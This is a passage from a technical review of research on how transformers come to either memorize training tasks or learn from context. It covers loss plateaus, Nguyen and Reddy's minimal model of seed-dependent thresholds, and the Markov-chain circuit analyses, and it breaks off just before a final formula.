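Limited capacity can explain why memorizing becomes the worse option as K increases. It explains the split between seeds less well, since all 32 networks at a given K have the same capacity. Nguyen and Reddy attribute the switch in their task to how fast each strategy develops, and Gibson and colleagues conclude that speed matters in some settings and capacity in others.

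### Stuck before either strategy

Some networks neither memorized nor generalized before training stopped. With 65,536 tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, the loss stayed close to log 10 (about 2.30) for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. A network that gives all ten labels equal probability has a loss of log 10.

Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024) describe this state in a way that fits the number in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*. They trained transformers to infer mathematical functions from examples and found that during the plateau the output closely matched the best prediction possible without using the context. When every permutation of the labels is equally likely, the best such prediction for a digit gives each label a probability of one-tenth.

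During the plateau in the digit task, the training loss fell slightly while the loss on new tasks rose, which suggests that the networks were memorizing small irregularities in the training data. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that this slight memorization helps the networks start learning from context.

Kirsch and colleagues varied the batch size, the number of sequences that the network processes before each adjustment of its weights, from 8 to 4,096. With larger batches, the networks left the plateau after fewer adjustments, following a power law, probably because averaging over more sequences makes each adjustment less noisy. But they processed more sequences in total before leaving it. Training on more tasks made the plateau longer.

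Batch size also affected which strategy a network had after 50,000 steps. Networks with too few tasks memorized, those with enough tasks and a large enough batch generalized, and those with too many tasks for their batch size were still on the plateau. Kirsch and colleagues point out that this last group might have memorized or generalized later. Networks on the plateau and networks that have memorized both fail on new tasks, but testing them on familiar tasks distinguishes them, because only those that have memorized do well.

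The training algorithm also affected how long the plateau lasted. Kirsch and colleagues used Adam, which enlarges the adjustments to weights whose learning signal is small, up to a limit set by a constant. The signals on the plateau were so small that this limit took effect, and lowering the constant shortened the plateau by more than half.

### Easy examples as a way out

The most effective change was to the data. Kirsch and colleagues used one fixed arrangement of the labels for a fraction of each batch, instead of shuffling them at random for every sequence. A larger fraction shortened the plateau, and a large enough one removed it. The networks memorized at first, and their loss on new tasks rose. They later generalized even when the fraction was large, which surprised Kirsch and colleagues.

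More variety can thus lengthen or shorten the plateau, depending on the kind of variety. In the digit task, additional tasks are all of one type, and they lengthen it. Kim and colleagues shortened it by mixing different types of function. A transformer trained only on linear regression took about 35,600 steps to leave the plateau, but about 1,900 when the training data also included five other types, with the same batch size. The researchers suggest that the types share some structure that the network learns faster from a mixture. Their networks received freshly drawn functions throughout training, so there was no fixed set to memorize, and the result concerns only how soon learning from context begins.

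Musat and colleagues found that a memorized lookup weakens the learning signal for an induction head, which seems to conflict with the benefit of biased labels. The two results are compatible if memorization solves only part of the data. With partly fixed labels, the network still makes errors on the shuffled sequences that memorizing the fixed arrangement cannot remove, while the easy sequences may teach it something reusable about the images. Kirsch and colleagues leave the mechanism open, but they suspect that language also contains easily memorized parts that help general learning get started.

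## A one-layer model: why the seed decides near the threshold

The experiments with transformed digits did not explain how the seed determines which of two strategies a transformer learns. Nguyen and Reddy studied a much smaller transformer in which the seed has the same effect. It has a single attention layer and is simple enough to approximate with two equations. In their account, memorizing and copying develop at the same time in different parts of the network. Copying can develop only while memorizing still leaves errors to correct, and the starting weights determine whether it has enough time.

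### One token per pair

Before training, Nguyen and Reddy draw K items, each a list of 63 random numbers, and randomly label each item +1 or −1. Every training sequence contains N = 100 of these labeled items, followed by a query that repeats one of the 100 without its label. The answer is always in the context, but items never change labels, so a network can also memorize all K labels and ignore the context.

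In the one-layer model, each item shares a token with its label, so a single attention layer can find the query's copy and read its label. In the character task, an induction head needs two layers because items and labels are separate tokens. The one-layer model then passes the query and the attention layer's output to a three-layer MLP with 512 units per hidden layer.

Chance is 50% on both the context probe and the weights probe. Networks trained on far fewer than 10,000 pairs passed only the weights probe, while those trained on far more passed only the context probe. Close to 10,000 pairs, the outcome depended on the seed.

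### Two strengths and a sum

More than 12,000 weights control attention in this transformer, and the output of attention passes through the MLP, which makes the two hard to separate. Nguyen and Reddy therefore built their simplified, or minimal, model, which adds a score from attention to a score from the MLP:

$$z=\phi(x_q)+w\sum_{j=1}^{N}a_j\,\ell_j,\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{\beta\,x_j\cdot x_q}}{\sum_k e^{\beta\,x_k\cdot x_q}}.$$

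Here x_q is the query, φ is the MLP, ℓⱼ is the label of the j-th pair and aⱼ is the share of attention that pair receives. The product xⱼ · x_q is about 1 for the query's copy and about 0 for the other items. As before, β sets how strongly attention favors a match. The new number, w, sets how strongly the prediction follows the labels that attention brings in. The model gives the label +1 probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). When β and w are both large, the model has learned to use the context.

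Nguyen and Reddy make two assumptions that they don't derive from the transformer. The first, the independence assumption, is that the MLP does all the memorizing, attention does all the copying, and neither changes what the other computes. The second is that β and w capture everything important about how attention learns. The minimal model is meant to imitate the transformer's behavior, and when they trained it the same way, it showed the same sharp threshold and the same sudden appearance of in-context learning (ICL).

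### The loss early in training

Let m be the MLP's score in favor of an item's correct label, and let angle brackets denote an average over the training items. While β and w are still small, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}\approx\left\langle\log(1+e^{-m})\right\rangle-\frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}w-\frac{c_2w^2}{2}\right).$$

The number c₁ = ⟨σ(−m)⟩ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. It starts at about 1/2 and falls toward zero as the MLP memorizes. The number c₂ = 1 − ⟨σ(−m)²⟩/c₁ also depends only on the MLP and rises from about 1/2 toward 1.

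The term e^β w combines two benefits of using the context. One part, (e^β − 1)w, comes from extra attention to the query's copy. The remaining w comes from the majority label in the context. When β is zero, attention spreads evenly, and its output is the average of the 100 labels. The query is a copy of one of those 100 items, so its label is slightly more likely to be the majority label, and always naming that label would be right about 54% of the time. The w² term is the penalty for following the majority when it is wrong.

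The first term of the loss does not contain β or w, and the second term is small because it is divided by N. The MLP therefore memorizes almost as if the attention layer were absent. However, the MLP strongly affects the attention layer, because c₁ multiplies everything that attention can gain.

### Why copying arrives late and suddenly

Training moves β and w in the direction that lowers the loss:

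$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta}-c_2w\right),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}.$$

If w starts at zero, the gradient for β is zero at first. The majority hint makes w grow, and once w is positive, attending to the match reduces the loss, so β grows too. A larger β then makes both grow faster. If w starts slightly below zero, it still increases under the first equation. So in this model every network eventually learns to copy, unless the MLP removes the errors first.

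To find out how long this takes, Nguyen and Reddy drop the term c₂w, which is small near the start. Dividing one equation by the other then gives dw/dβ = 1/w. With w starting at zero and β at β₀, this means that w² = 2(β − β₀). Putting this into the equation for β gives

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{c_1}{N}\,e^{\beta}\sqrt{2(\beta-\beta_0)}.$$

Under this equation β reaches infinity in a finite time, which stands for the moment when the network acquires ICL. Integrating from β₀ to infinity gives the condition for that moment:

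$$N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}\approx I_K(t),\qquad I_K(t)=2\int_0^t c_1(t')\,dt'.$$

Suppose first that the MLP cannot memorize anything because the items are new at every step. Then c₁ stays at 1/2, I_K(t) is simply t, and the acquisition time is

$$t_{\text{ICL}}\approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta_0}.$$

With N = 100, this is about 251e^(−β₀). The unit is arbitrary because the theory gives the number of training steps only up to a constant factor.

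The formula for β also shows why the improvement looks abrupt. A network that starts at β = 0 reaches β = 1 after about 84% of the wait, when the matching pair still receives less than 3% of the attention. It reaches β = 3 after almost 99% of the wait, when that pair receives about 17%. A plot of accuracy alone would show a long plateau and then a jump, although β grows throughout.

### How memorizing stops the clock

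When the MLP does memorize, I_K(t) works like a clock that slows down. It advances one unit per unit of time at the start, half as fast once c₁ has fallen to 1/4, and hardly at all once the MLP knows nearly every label. Its final reading, I_K(∞), measures how long the MLP takes to memorize K pairs. A network acquires ICL only if

$$t_{\text{ICL}}<I_K(\infty).$$

With N = 100 and a training set for which the clock stops at 250 units, a network that starts with β₀ = +0.1 needs about 227 units, so it acquires ICL. A network with the same design and training data that starts with β₀ = −0.1 needs about 277 units, so it never acquires ICL.

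The slowing clock also explains why few networks acquire ICL late. Suppose, for illustration, that c₁ decays exponentially, so that the clock equals 250(1 − e^(−t/250)). The network that needs 227 units then reaches them at about t = 594. A network would acquire ICL after t = 1,000 only if it started with β₀ between about 0.003 and 0.021. Almost every seed gives a β₀ outside that range, so its network either acquires ICL fairly early or never does.

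Musat and colleagues used data in which some queries involve tokens too rare to memorize, so memorization could delay copying but not prevent it. Nguyen and Reddy's K items are all equally common, so an MLP with enough capacity can memorize them all and permanently prevent copying. Their equations also imply that if item frequencies instead follow a Zipf distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, rare items that the MLP has not memorized dominate the loss, which favors ICL.

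### From memorization time to a threshold

The remaining question is how memorization time depends on the number of pairs. Nguyen and Reddy knew of no theory that would answer it, so they measured it. They trained the MLP on its own, with no attention layer, to memorize between 500 and 50,000 pairs, and found a power law:

$$I_K(\infty)\propto K^{\nu},\qquad \nu\approx0.7.$$

Ten times as many pairs take about five times as long to memorize. Three seeds at each size gave almost identical curves. If memorization takes about the same time whatever the seed, most of the difference between runs must come from how soon copying takes off, which in this model depends on β₀.

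At the threshold K*, the time needed for copying equals the time needed for memorizing. Setting K^ν proportional to Ne^(−β₀) gives

$$K^*\propto N^{1/\nu}e^{-\beta_0/\nu}.$$

Strictly speaking, then, each network has its own threshold. The table shows how widely the thresholds vary for N = 100. It assumes that a network starting at β₀ = 0 has a threshold of 10,000 pairs and that the clock for 10,000 pairs stops at 250 units.

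| Starting value β₀ | Units needed to acquire ICL | Outcome with 10,000 pairs | That network's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 186 | Learns from context | About 6,500 pairs |
| +0.1 | 227 | Learns from context | About 8,700 pairs |
| −0.1 | 277 | Memorizes | About 11,500 pairs |
| −0.3 | 338 | Memorizes | About 15,400 pairs |

All four networks memorize with 3,000 pairs and learn from context with 30,000. The seed changes the outcome only when K lies between the lowest and highest thresholds. A wider spread of starting values would widen that range.

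### Tests on the full transformer

Nguyen and Reddy then checked the predictions on the one-layer transformer itself, where attention has all its weights and feeds into the MLP.

For each of several context lengths N, the researchers varied K and located the threshold by fitting an S-shaped curve to accuracy on the context probe. The threshold grew as N to the power 1.41, close to the predicted exponent of 1/ν, or about 1.43. Such a close match is partly luck, because ν is only known to be "about 0.7". A value of 0.65 would have predicted 1.54, and 0.75 would have predicted 1.33. Still, this is the most persuasive of the tests, because ν came from networks that had no attention layer and were never given a context. The result also counts against a fixed limit on memory as the explanation. Storing K labels takes the same room whether the context holds 50 pairs or 200, so such a limit would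 give no obvious reason for the threshold to rise with N.

To measure acquisition times without interference from memorizing, Nguyen and Reddy drew a new dataset at every training step. They recorded when accuracy on the context probe first exceeded 95%, using about 100 seeds for each N according to the main text (at least 130 according to an appendix caption). The median time grew in proportion to N, as predicted. A two-layer transformer gave the same result, with at least 29 seeds per length.

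The times also had the long tail that the formula predicts. Because β₀ appears in an exponent, lowering it changes the time more than raising it by the same amount. Moving β₀ from 0 to +0.5 shortens the time by about 99 units, while moving it to −0.5 lengthens it by about 163. If the starting values follow a bell curve, a few networks therefore take far longer than the rest. For strongly negative starting values, a separate calculation gives a time proportional to e^(−2β₀), which lengthens the tail further.

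The split among about 250 seeds near the threshold, described earlier, also agrees with the theory. But the histogram of acquisition times at K = 9,666 ends at about 450,000 steps, and no experiment can run long enough to confirm the theory's prediction that acquisition never happens for some seeds.

Another test bears on the independence assumption. If copying adds a score of w to the label it finds, then the loss should be about e^(−w) when the context contains a match. When there is no match, attention settles on whichever item happens to be most similar. That item's label is right half of the time, and when it is wrong, the loss is about w, so the average is about w/2. Together these give

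$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IWL}}\approx-\tfrac12\log\mathcal{L}_{\text{ICL}},$$

where the two losses are those on the weights probe and the context probe. The transformer followed this relation closely after it had acquired ICL. The relation has an odd consequence for the weights probe. A network with a loss of 0.001 on the context probe should have a loss of about 3.5 on the weights probe, five times the 0.69 it would get by giving both labels equal probability. Such a network copies a label with great confidence even when the context contains nothing relevant.

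In the theory, the split comes from β₀, but none of these experiments tests this by estimating β₀ from a network's starting weights and predicting whether that network will acquire ICL. The transformer has no single weight called β, so the estimate would have to come from the whole matrix that compares items. Without this test, the histogram is stronger evidence for the predicted shape of the distribution than for its predicted cause. The seed may also act in other ways, such as through the order of the data.

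### Why exactly balanced labels make more seeds fail

Normally the 100 labels in a context are random, so one label is usually a little more common than the other. Nguyen and Reddy also made a version of the data in which every context contains exactly 50 of each. This looks like a trivial change, but it removes the majority hint. The early loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}'\approx\left\langle\log(1+e^{-m})\right\rangle-\frac{c_1}{N}\,w\left(e^{\beta}-1\right).$$

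When β and w are both zero, the loss now has no slope in either. Near that point, w changes at a rate proportional to β, and β at a rate proportional to w, so their sum moves away from zero and keeps its initial sign. If w₀ + β₀ is positive, training leads to ICL, but if it is negative, both values become negative and training leads to a different solution. In the minimal model, starting values spread evenly around zero would send about half of the seeds each way. The point where both values are zero is the same kind of saddle that made Reddy's two-layer model unreliable when every label appeared exactly once.

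In the negative solution, β is very negative, so attention puts almost no weight on the query's copy and averages the other 99 labels. If the query's label is +1, those 99 contain 49 labels of +1 and 50 of −1, so their average is slightly negative. A negative w reverses the sign, and the prediction slightly favors the correct label. In principle the model can solve the balanced task this way, but w must be very large in magnitude, because a score of 4 in favor of the correct label requires w to be about −400. In ordinary contexts, where the other labels carry no information about the query's, this strategy performs at chance.

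Balanced labels also slow down the networks that move in the right direction. With N = 100 and c₁ at 1/2, a sum of 0.02 takes roughly 780 time units to grow to 1, about three times as long as the whole wait with random labels. This gives the MLP more time to finish memorizing, which should raise the threshold.

Both effects appear in the full transformer. Nguyen and Reddy trained at least 20 seeds for each K on balanced data, and counted a network as having acquired ICL if it ended with more than 75% accuracy on the context probe. The threshold was much higher than with random labels, and a smaller share of seeds acquired ICL. At K = 31,336, more than three times the usual threshold, many networks never did, and some settled at intermediate accuracy.

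With random labels, all networks move toward ICL, and the seed affects only how quickly they reach it. More training data would bring the slow ones to ICL as well, because it gives the MLP more to memorize. With balanced labels, the seed can also determine the direction in which a network starts. If that direction is wrong, longer memorization alone will not bring the network to ICL.

### Limited room or limited time

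Nguyen and Reddy also express the limited-capacity explanation in terms of the clock. If the MLP cannot store all K labels, c₁ never reaches zero, I_K(t) grows without limit, and the network eventually acquires ICL whatever its seed. The threshold is the smallest K that exceeds the MLP's capacity. If the MLP can store them all, I_K(∞) is finite, and the outcome depends on speed.

Their network belongs to the second case. On its own, the MLP memorized quickly enough for I_K(∞) to be finite with as many as 50,000 pairs, about five times the threshold. A network trained on 20,000 pairs therefore learns from context even though it has the capacity to memorize them all.

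The explanation does not fully fit the transformed digits. Near that threshold, the memorizing networks had the higher training loss, so they still had errors to correct. In Nguyen and Reddy's equations, learning continues while errors remain, so those networks should eventually have learned to generalize. Perhaps training stopped too early, or perhaps learning to generalize from transformed images involves obstacles that the two equations lack, such as the balanced-label saddle. The digit experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. For Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues later found a threshold set by speed and a higher one that they attribute to limited capacity.

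Wurgaft, Lubana, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the transition without a race between circuits. They describe training as a gradual weighing of two ideal strategies, memorizing the training tasks and generalizing, by the loss and complexity of each. Memorizing more tasks takes a more complex solution, so the network needs more training before the lower loss outweighs the added complexity. With three fitted numbers, their formula closely predicted the outputs of transformers on three kinds of task, including a version of Nguyen and Reddy's.

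The two explanations may partly overlap, since a more complex solution could take longer to learn. But they differ on the role of the seed. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues depends on the number of tasks and the amount of training, not on the starting weights, so it gives the same prediction for every seed. We can use it to locate the transition, but not to explain why two networks with the same number of tasks and amount of training end up with different strategies.

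*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* uses a gate instead of adding scores. Its theory compares how accurate recall and copying become with more data. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, however, the network can fail to learn the better predictor. Once it has memorized all its training data, it still fails on new items, but it has no training errors left to learn copying from.

### Where the simplifications show

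Putting each item and its label in one token removes a step that most transformers have to learn, which changes the calculation. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analyzed a two-layer, attention-only network that receives items and labels as separate tokens. They reduced its induction head to the same three strengths as in Reddy's formula. Starting from zero, the readout develops first, in time proportional to N, while the two attention strengths take time proportional to N².

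The extra factor of N comes from the untrained first layer. Before it has learned to attend to the previous token, it averages over many positions, so each label carries information about its own item at only about 1/N of full strength. The second layer has to learn matching from this weak signal while its attention is also spread over N pairs. *The emergence of sparse attention* measured a wait that grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, which is closer to this result than to Nguyen and Reddy's. Nguyen and Reddy's two-layer network still showed linear growth, which suggests that the shared token, not the number of layers, is responsible for it.

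If copying takes time proportional to N² and memorizing still follows the same power law, the threshold should grow as N to the power 2/ν, an exponent of about 2.9 instead of 1.43. Doubling the context would then raise the threshold about sevenfold instead of by a factor of 2.7. The work on the two-layer network does not test this, because its training data contain nothing to memorize.

The derivation also assumes that the product of two different items is exactly zero. With 63 random numbers per item, the product typically differs from zero by about 0.13. One such overlap is small compared with a match of 1, but a long enough context will contain some items that resemble the query by chance. Nguyen and Reddy expect the theory to fail when N is large enough relative to the number of dimensions, but they haven't worked out how large. They also use exact copies as matches, whereas the earlier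 experiments used many different drawings of each character or digit. Since ν comes from one kind of MLP trained in one way, another network could have a different exponent.

The assumption that the two strategies develop independently is the one most likely to fail in larger networks. Nguyen and Reddy point out that a real transformer may send the output of attention through the MLP, so that a change to either component affects both strategies. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found two strategies that share most of a transformer's second layer, and the slow growth of one helps the other to form. Both papers nevertheless agree that copying appears only if the competing strategy has not already finished developing.

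## Markov chains: four strategies and two thresholds

In the Markov-chain task, a network can memorize in two ways and generalize in two ways, whereas Nguyen and Reddy's model has one way to memorize and one way to use the context. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) introduced the task and identified these four strategies in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*. Gibson and colleagues later traced the circuit behind each strategy and estimated the two thresholds in the number of chains.

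### Predicting the next state

A Markov chain with ten states is defined by a table of 100 probabilities, ten for each current state. Before training, Park and colleagues draw K of these tables at random, with every possible set of ten probabilities equally likely. To make a training sequence, they pick one of the K chains and run it for 512 steps. A two-layer transformer predicts each state from the ones before it. Every training step uses new sequences, so the network can memorize the K tables but not the sequences.

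A smaller example shows how the four strategies differ. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and two training chains. The "sticky" chain repeats its current state with probability 0.9, and the "restless" chain does so with probability 0.2. The context is A A B B B A A A, and the network has to predict the probability that the next state is A.

| Strategy | What it takes from the context | Calculation | Probability of A |
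|---|---|---|---|
| Generalize from single states | 5 of the 8 states are A | (5 + 1) / (8 + 2) | 0.60 |
| Generalize from pairs | A followed A in 3 of 4 cases | (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) | 0.67 |
| Memorize, identify the chain from single states | Both chains are equally likely | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Memorize, identify the chain from pairs | 5 repeats and 2 switches, so the sticky chain is 97% likely | 0.97 × 0.9 + 0.03 × 0.2 | 0.88 |

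The extra 1 for each state in the first two rows keeps an unseen state from getting a probability of zero. The 97% in the last row comes from comparing the probability of the context's seven steps under each chain. That probability is 0.9⁵ × 0.1², or about 0.0059, for the sticky chain and 0.2⁵ × 0.8², or about 0.0002, for the restless chain.

Both training chains spend half their time in each state, so counting single states cannot tell them apart. Random ten-state chains differ in how often they visit each state, so counting single states works for them, but slowly. Gibson and colleagues calculated that with 128 chains, memorizing from pairs comes close to its best performance after about 100 states, while memorizing from single states needs about 1,000. Generalizing from pairs needs about 10,000 to perform as well, because it has to estimate every probability from the sequence.

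The ranking of the strategies changes on a new chain. Suppose the sequence comes from a chain that repeats its state with probability 0.6. As the context gets longer, generalizing from pairs gives a prediction that approaches 0.6, while memorizing from pairs puts more and more weight on the sticky chain, so its prediction approaches 0.9. With no context, memorizing from pairs averages the two familiar chains and predicts 0.55, which is much closer to 0.6. Park and colleagues found the same effect with ten states. The familiar chain nearest to a new one is usually a worse guide to it than the average of all the familiar chains, so a longer context makes a memorizing strategy worse on new chains.

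### Which strategy appears when

Park and colleagues used two tests to identify a network's strategy. First, they shuffled the context, which keeps the number of times each state occurs but destroys the pairs of adjacent states, so it harms only a network that relies on those pairs. Second, to detect memorizing, they gave the network a sequence from a new chain and checked whether its predictions were closer to one of the training chains than to any chain in an equally large set of fresh ones. Gibson and colleagues instead compared the network's predictions with those of the four ideal strategies.

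Networks first generalized from single states, whatever the number of chains. With few chains, they then memorized, first from single states and gradually from pairs. With many chains, they switched abruptly to generalizing from pairs. With an intermediate number, they made the same switch but later gradually shifted to memorizing from pairs.

Some networks mix strategies. Park and colleagues described each network's predictions as a weighted average of the four strategies, and fitted the weights using familiar chains only. From these weights, they could predict how well the network would do on new chains, including the later decline in its performance. In some runs, the loss on familiar chains fell smoothly while the weights changed a great deal.

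### The circuit that handles new chains

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues divided the network into 23 connections between its parts. For each connection, they replaced what it carried with its average over many sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the connections that mattered, then cut all the others at once to see whether the remaining circuit still worked.

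Networks that generalize from pairs use a statistical version of the induction head, which averages the states that followed each earlier occurrence of the current state. In the two-state example, the states that followed earlier A's are A, B, A and A, so the average is three-quarters A, the pair count that the strategy needs.

This circuit took about the same time to form at every K above the first threshold. To study how it forms, Gibson and colleagues derived a simpler network with attention only and an unlimited supply of chains. Two numbers dominate its learning: δ, the strength of attention to the previous state, and β, the strength of attention to a match. While both are small, they grow at the rates

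$$\frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx\frac{I\,H_N}{3N},\qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt}\approx\frac{F}{3N},$$

where N is the length of the sequence, H_N is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, and I and F are positive constants that depend on the chains.

F is positive because random chains return to a given state two steps later about 10.8% of the time, averaged over the ten states, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The previous state is therefore a slightly useful guess for the next one, so training favors attending to it in the first layer long before the second layer can use that information. When the researchers removed this tendency to return by redrawing the second-to-last state of each sequence, δ grew with the square of time, as the theory predicts, instead of in proportion to time.

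Because both rates are positive, training moves every network toward the induction head. The seed therefore can't send a network in the wrong direction, although it could in Nguyen and Reddy's task with balanced labels. The theory is less useful for predicting when the induction head forms, because its formula for that time failed for networks that encode position by rotating vectors, a common method that the main transformer also uses.

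### The circuit that recognizes familiar chains

Networks that memorize from pairs use a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. It computes

$$\varphi_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda(s_{i-1},s_i),\qquad \hat\pi_n=\psi(s_n,\varphi_n).$$

The first attention layer and the first MLP turn each pair of neighboring states into a vector, λ. The second attention layer spreads its attention over the whole sequence, instead of picking out matches, and averages these vectors into a single one, φ, called the task vector. The second MLP, ψ, combines the task vector with the current state to produce the probabilities of the next state, π̂.

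A task vector would need only one number if the only chains to distinguish were a sticky one and a restless one. If λ were 1 for the transitions AA and BB and 0 for AB and BA, its average over a long sequence would be about 0.9 for the sticky chain and 0.2 for the restless one.

This requires the first MLP. Without it, λ could only be the sum of a term for the first state and a term for the second. The average of such a sum depends only on how often each state occurs, so the sticky and restless chains would get the same task vector. This helps explain why a one-layer transformer developed neither of the pair strategies.

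The task vector mostly identifies the chain rather than just listing the pair frequencies. Gibson and colleagues trained linear decoders to read each kind of information from it. When the number of chains was small enough for the size of the network, the chain's identity was easier to read than it would be if the vector only recorded pair frequencies. The transition probabilities appear to be stored in the second MLP. Park and colleagues had already found individual neurons there whose output weights matched rows of the training chains' transition tables. These neurons were present when the networks memorized from pairs, but not while the same networks were generalizing.

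### Swapping the task vector

If the second MLP uses the task vector to identify the chain, replacing that vector should change the prediction. Gibson and colleagues ran a memorizing network on a sequence from one chain and saved the second attention layer's output at every position. They then ran the network on a sequence from another chain and replaced that layer's output with the saved one.

As expected from the circuit, the network applied the first chain's transition probabilities to the current state of the second sequence. In the two-state example, a network reading a long sequence that ends in A and comes from the sticky chain would normally give another A a probability of about 0.9, but with a task vector from the restless chain it would give about 0.2.

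The swap worked in both directions. It also worked in networks that memorized from single states, where the first attention layer supplies the task vector. Since the swap changes only the task vector, these results are direct evidence that the vector causes the choice of chain, which could not be established with the decoders.

The evidence for the rest of the circuit is weaker. In a network trained on 32 chains, the traced connections alone reproduced the predictions fairly well. With 64 or 128 chains, reproducing the predictions took many more connections, although the swap still worked. Gibson and colleagues associate the extra connections with values of K above the first threshold, but 64 is below their estimate of that threshold.

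A network can also use a task vector to generalize. In another experiment, Gibson and colleagues forced the second attention layer to spread its attention evenly, which rules out an induction head. The network could still learn to predict new chains once its vectors had about 100 numbers, one for each possible pair of states. A network can therefore pass the context probe without an induction head.

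### Ninety-four chains

To locate the first threshold, Gibson and colleagues measured the share of the second layer's attention that goes to positions that follow an earlier copy of the current state. They counted a network as having an induction head if this share exceeded 45% at any point in the first 10,000 steps. By this measure, the threshold is about 94 chains.

They then trained 64 networks with different seeds at K = 94. Some formed an induction head early, others had not formed one after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between. Nguyen and Reddy found the same kind of split with labeled items. The text doesn't give the size of each group. It also doesn't specify whether all 64 networks trained on the same 94 chains, so differences in the data could explain part of the split.

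A separate comparison of 16 seeds shows how sharp the switch is as K increases. But its graph lines up the seeds at their own thresholds, so it doesn't show how much those thresholds vary. That variation determines the range of K over which the seed can change the outcome.

Gibson and colleagues explain the split with a simplified model in which the network's prediction is a weighted average of two circuits' predictions:

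$$\hat\pi\approx\vartheta\,\hat\pi_a+(1-\vartheta)\,\hat\pi_b.$$

Training increases ϑ when circuit a gives the correct next state a higher probability than circuit b does. The weights also scale each circuit's learning signal, by ϑ for a and by 1 − ϑ for b. Suppose a is the induction head, b is the memorizing circuit, and the two start with equal weight. If the memorizing circuit is slightly more accurate early on, ϑ falls. When ϑ reaches 0.1, the induction head's learning signal is multiplied by 0.1, down from 0.5 at the start. A small early lead can grow into a large one this way, even if the other circuit would eventually have been better.

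In Nguyen and Reddy's model, copying stops developing because memorizing leaves no errors to correct. With this kind of weighting, though, a circuit can lose most of its learning signal while many errors remain. That might help explain why some networks trained on transformed digits kept memorizing at a higher loss than the networks that generalized.

### Changing the speed of each circuit

If speed sets the threshold, slowing the induction head or speeding up memorization should raise it. Gibson and colleagues tried both, with four seeds each.

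To make the induction head learn more slowly, the researchers reduced the learning signal for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size. They left the network's calculations unchanged and trained it ten times longer to compensate. The threshold roughly doubled rather than rising tenfold, probably because only one part of the circuit learned more slowly.

To speed up memorization, they gave each chain a learned vector and added it to the second MLP's input for every sequence from that chain. The network no longer had to identify the chain from the context, and the threshold rose about tenfold.

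Each change mainly affected the circuit it targeted. In a check with ordinary gradient descent, slowing the induction head did not delay memorization when there were few chains, and supplying the chain's identity did not affect generalization when there were many.

The slowing experiment is the more convincing of the two, because slower learning moved the threshold without changing the loss of either the strategy that relies on single states or the one that generalizes from pairs. This counts against the explanation that networks simply end up with whichever of these strategies has the lower loss. That explanation would also predict a threshold, because as K grows, single states become a poorer guide to which chain produced a sequence, and the first strategy's loss eventually exceeds the second's. Supplying the chain's identity changes more than speed, since it also removes the memorizing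 strategy's uncertainty and so lowers the loss it can reach.

The threshold also depends on the size of the network. Park and colleagues found that a network with vectors four times as long needed 16 times as many chains, 1,024 in all, before it generalized from pairs. They suggest that larger networks memorize sooner. Even 2,048 chains were almost never enough when each chain had only two states, which makes the tables much easier to memorize.

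Kirsch and colleagues had reported the opposite, that larger transformers were more likely to generalize. Park and colleagues reproduced that result when they trained every network for the same number of steps, and they attribute it to large networks learning faster per step. When they instead gave every network the same amount of computation, the small networks trained for many more steps and the advantage of size disappeared.

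### Seven thousand chains

Above the first threshold, networks generalize from pairs, but many of them later memorize. Gibson and colleagues measured how long this takes. They started the clock when the induction head formed and stopped it when the training loss fell below the best that generalizing can achieve, which is possible only with some memorization. The time grew roughly as

$$\Delta\tau\propto\frac{1}{(K_2^*-K)^{2}},$$

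with K₂* at about 7,000. By this formula, a network trained on 5,000 chains takes about four times as long to memorize as one trained on 3,000, and a network trained on 6,000 takes about 16 times as long. At 7,000 the time becomes infinite, so a network with more chains than that should generalize indefinitely.

A second estimate comes from counting the chains that a network memorizes. Gibson and colleagues counted a chain as memorized if the network's loss on it was at least 0.001 lower than ideal generalizing would give. Beyond about 256 chains, networks memorized only some of them, and the share fell as K increased. A straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

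Both figures are extrapolations, and no experiment can show directly that a network will never memorize. The agreement between 5,000 and 7,000 is reasonable evidence that a limit exists, but the limit's exact value remains uncertain.

To find out what sets the limit, Gibson and colleagues built a smaller network that contains only the task recognition circuit. They looked for the number of chains at which it stopped doing better than generalizing. Removing one of the second MLP's two hidden layers lowered this number about tenfold, while adding a layer to the first MLP hardly changed it. Longer task vectors raised this number steeply. Retrieving the right table therefore seems harder than recognizing the chain.

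This supports capacity as the explanation, and Gibson and colleagues call it the likely one. But a shallower MLP might also learn more slowly. Each of these runs stopped at 400,000 steps, so a network that needed more training would look the same as one that lacked capacity.

### Two routes to the same strategy

The later memorization changes how the split at 94 chains should be interpreted. Gibson and colleagues trained networks at several values of K for a million steps. Networks somewhat above the first threshold formed an induction head, then gradually switched to memorizing from pairs. Networks below it came to memorize from pairs without first generalizing from pairs. Memorizing from pairs has the lowest training loss of the four strategies, so training doesn't favor a return to any of the others.

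Both groups of networks at K = 94 should therefore end up memorizing from pairs. This is an inference from nearby values of K, since Gibson and colleagues do not report following the 64 networks long enough to confirm it. If it is correct, the bimodal outcomes at 50,000 steps are temporary. The seed determines whether a network generalizes for a while along the way, so stopping training at 50,000 steps gives one of two very different networks.

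### Loss against complexity

The trade-off between loss and complexity that Wurgaft and colleagues propose, introduced earlier, can be written as a formula. After t training steps, the balance between memorizing and generalizing is

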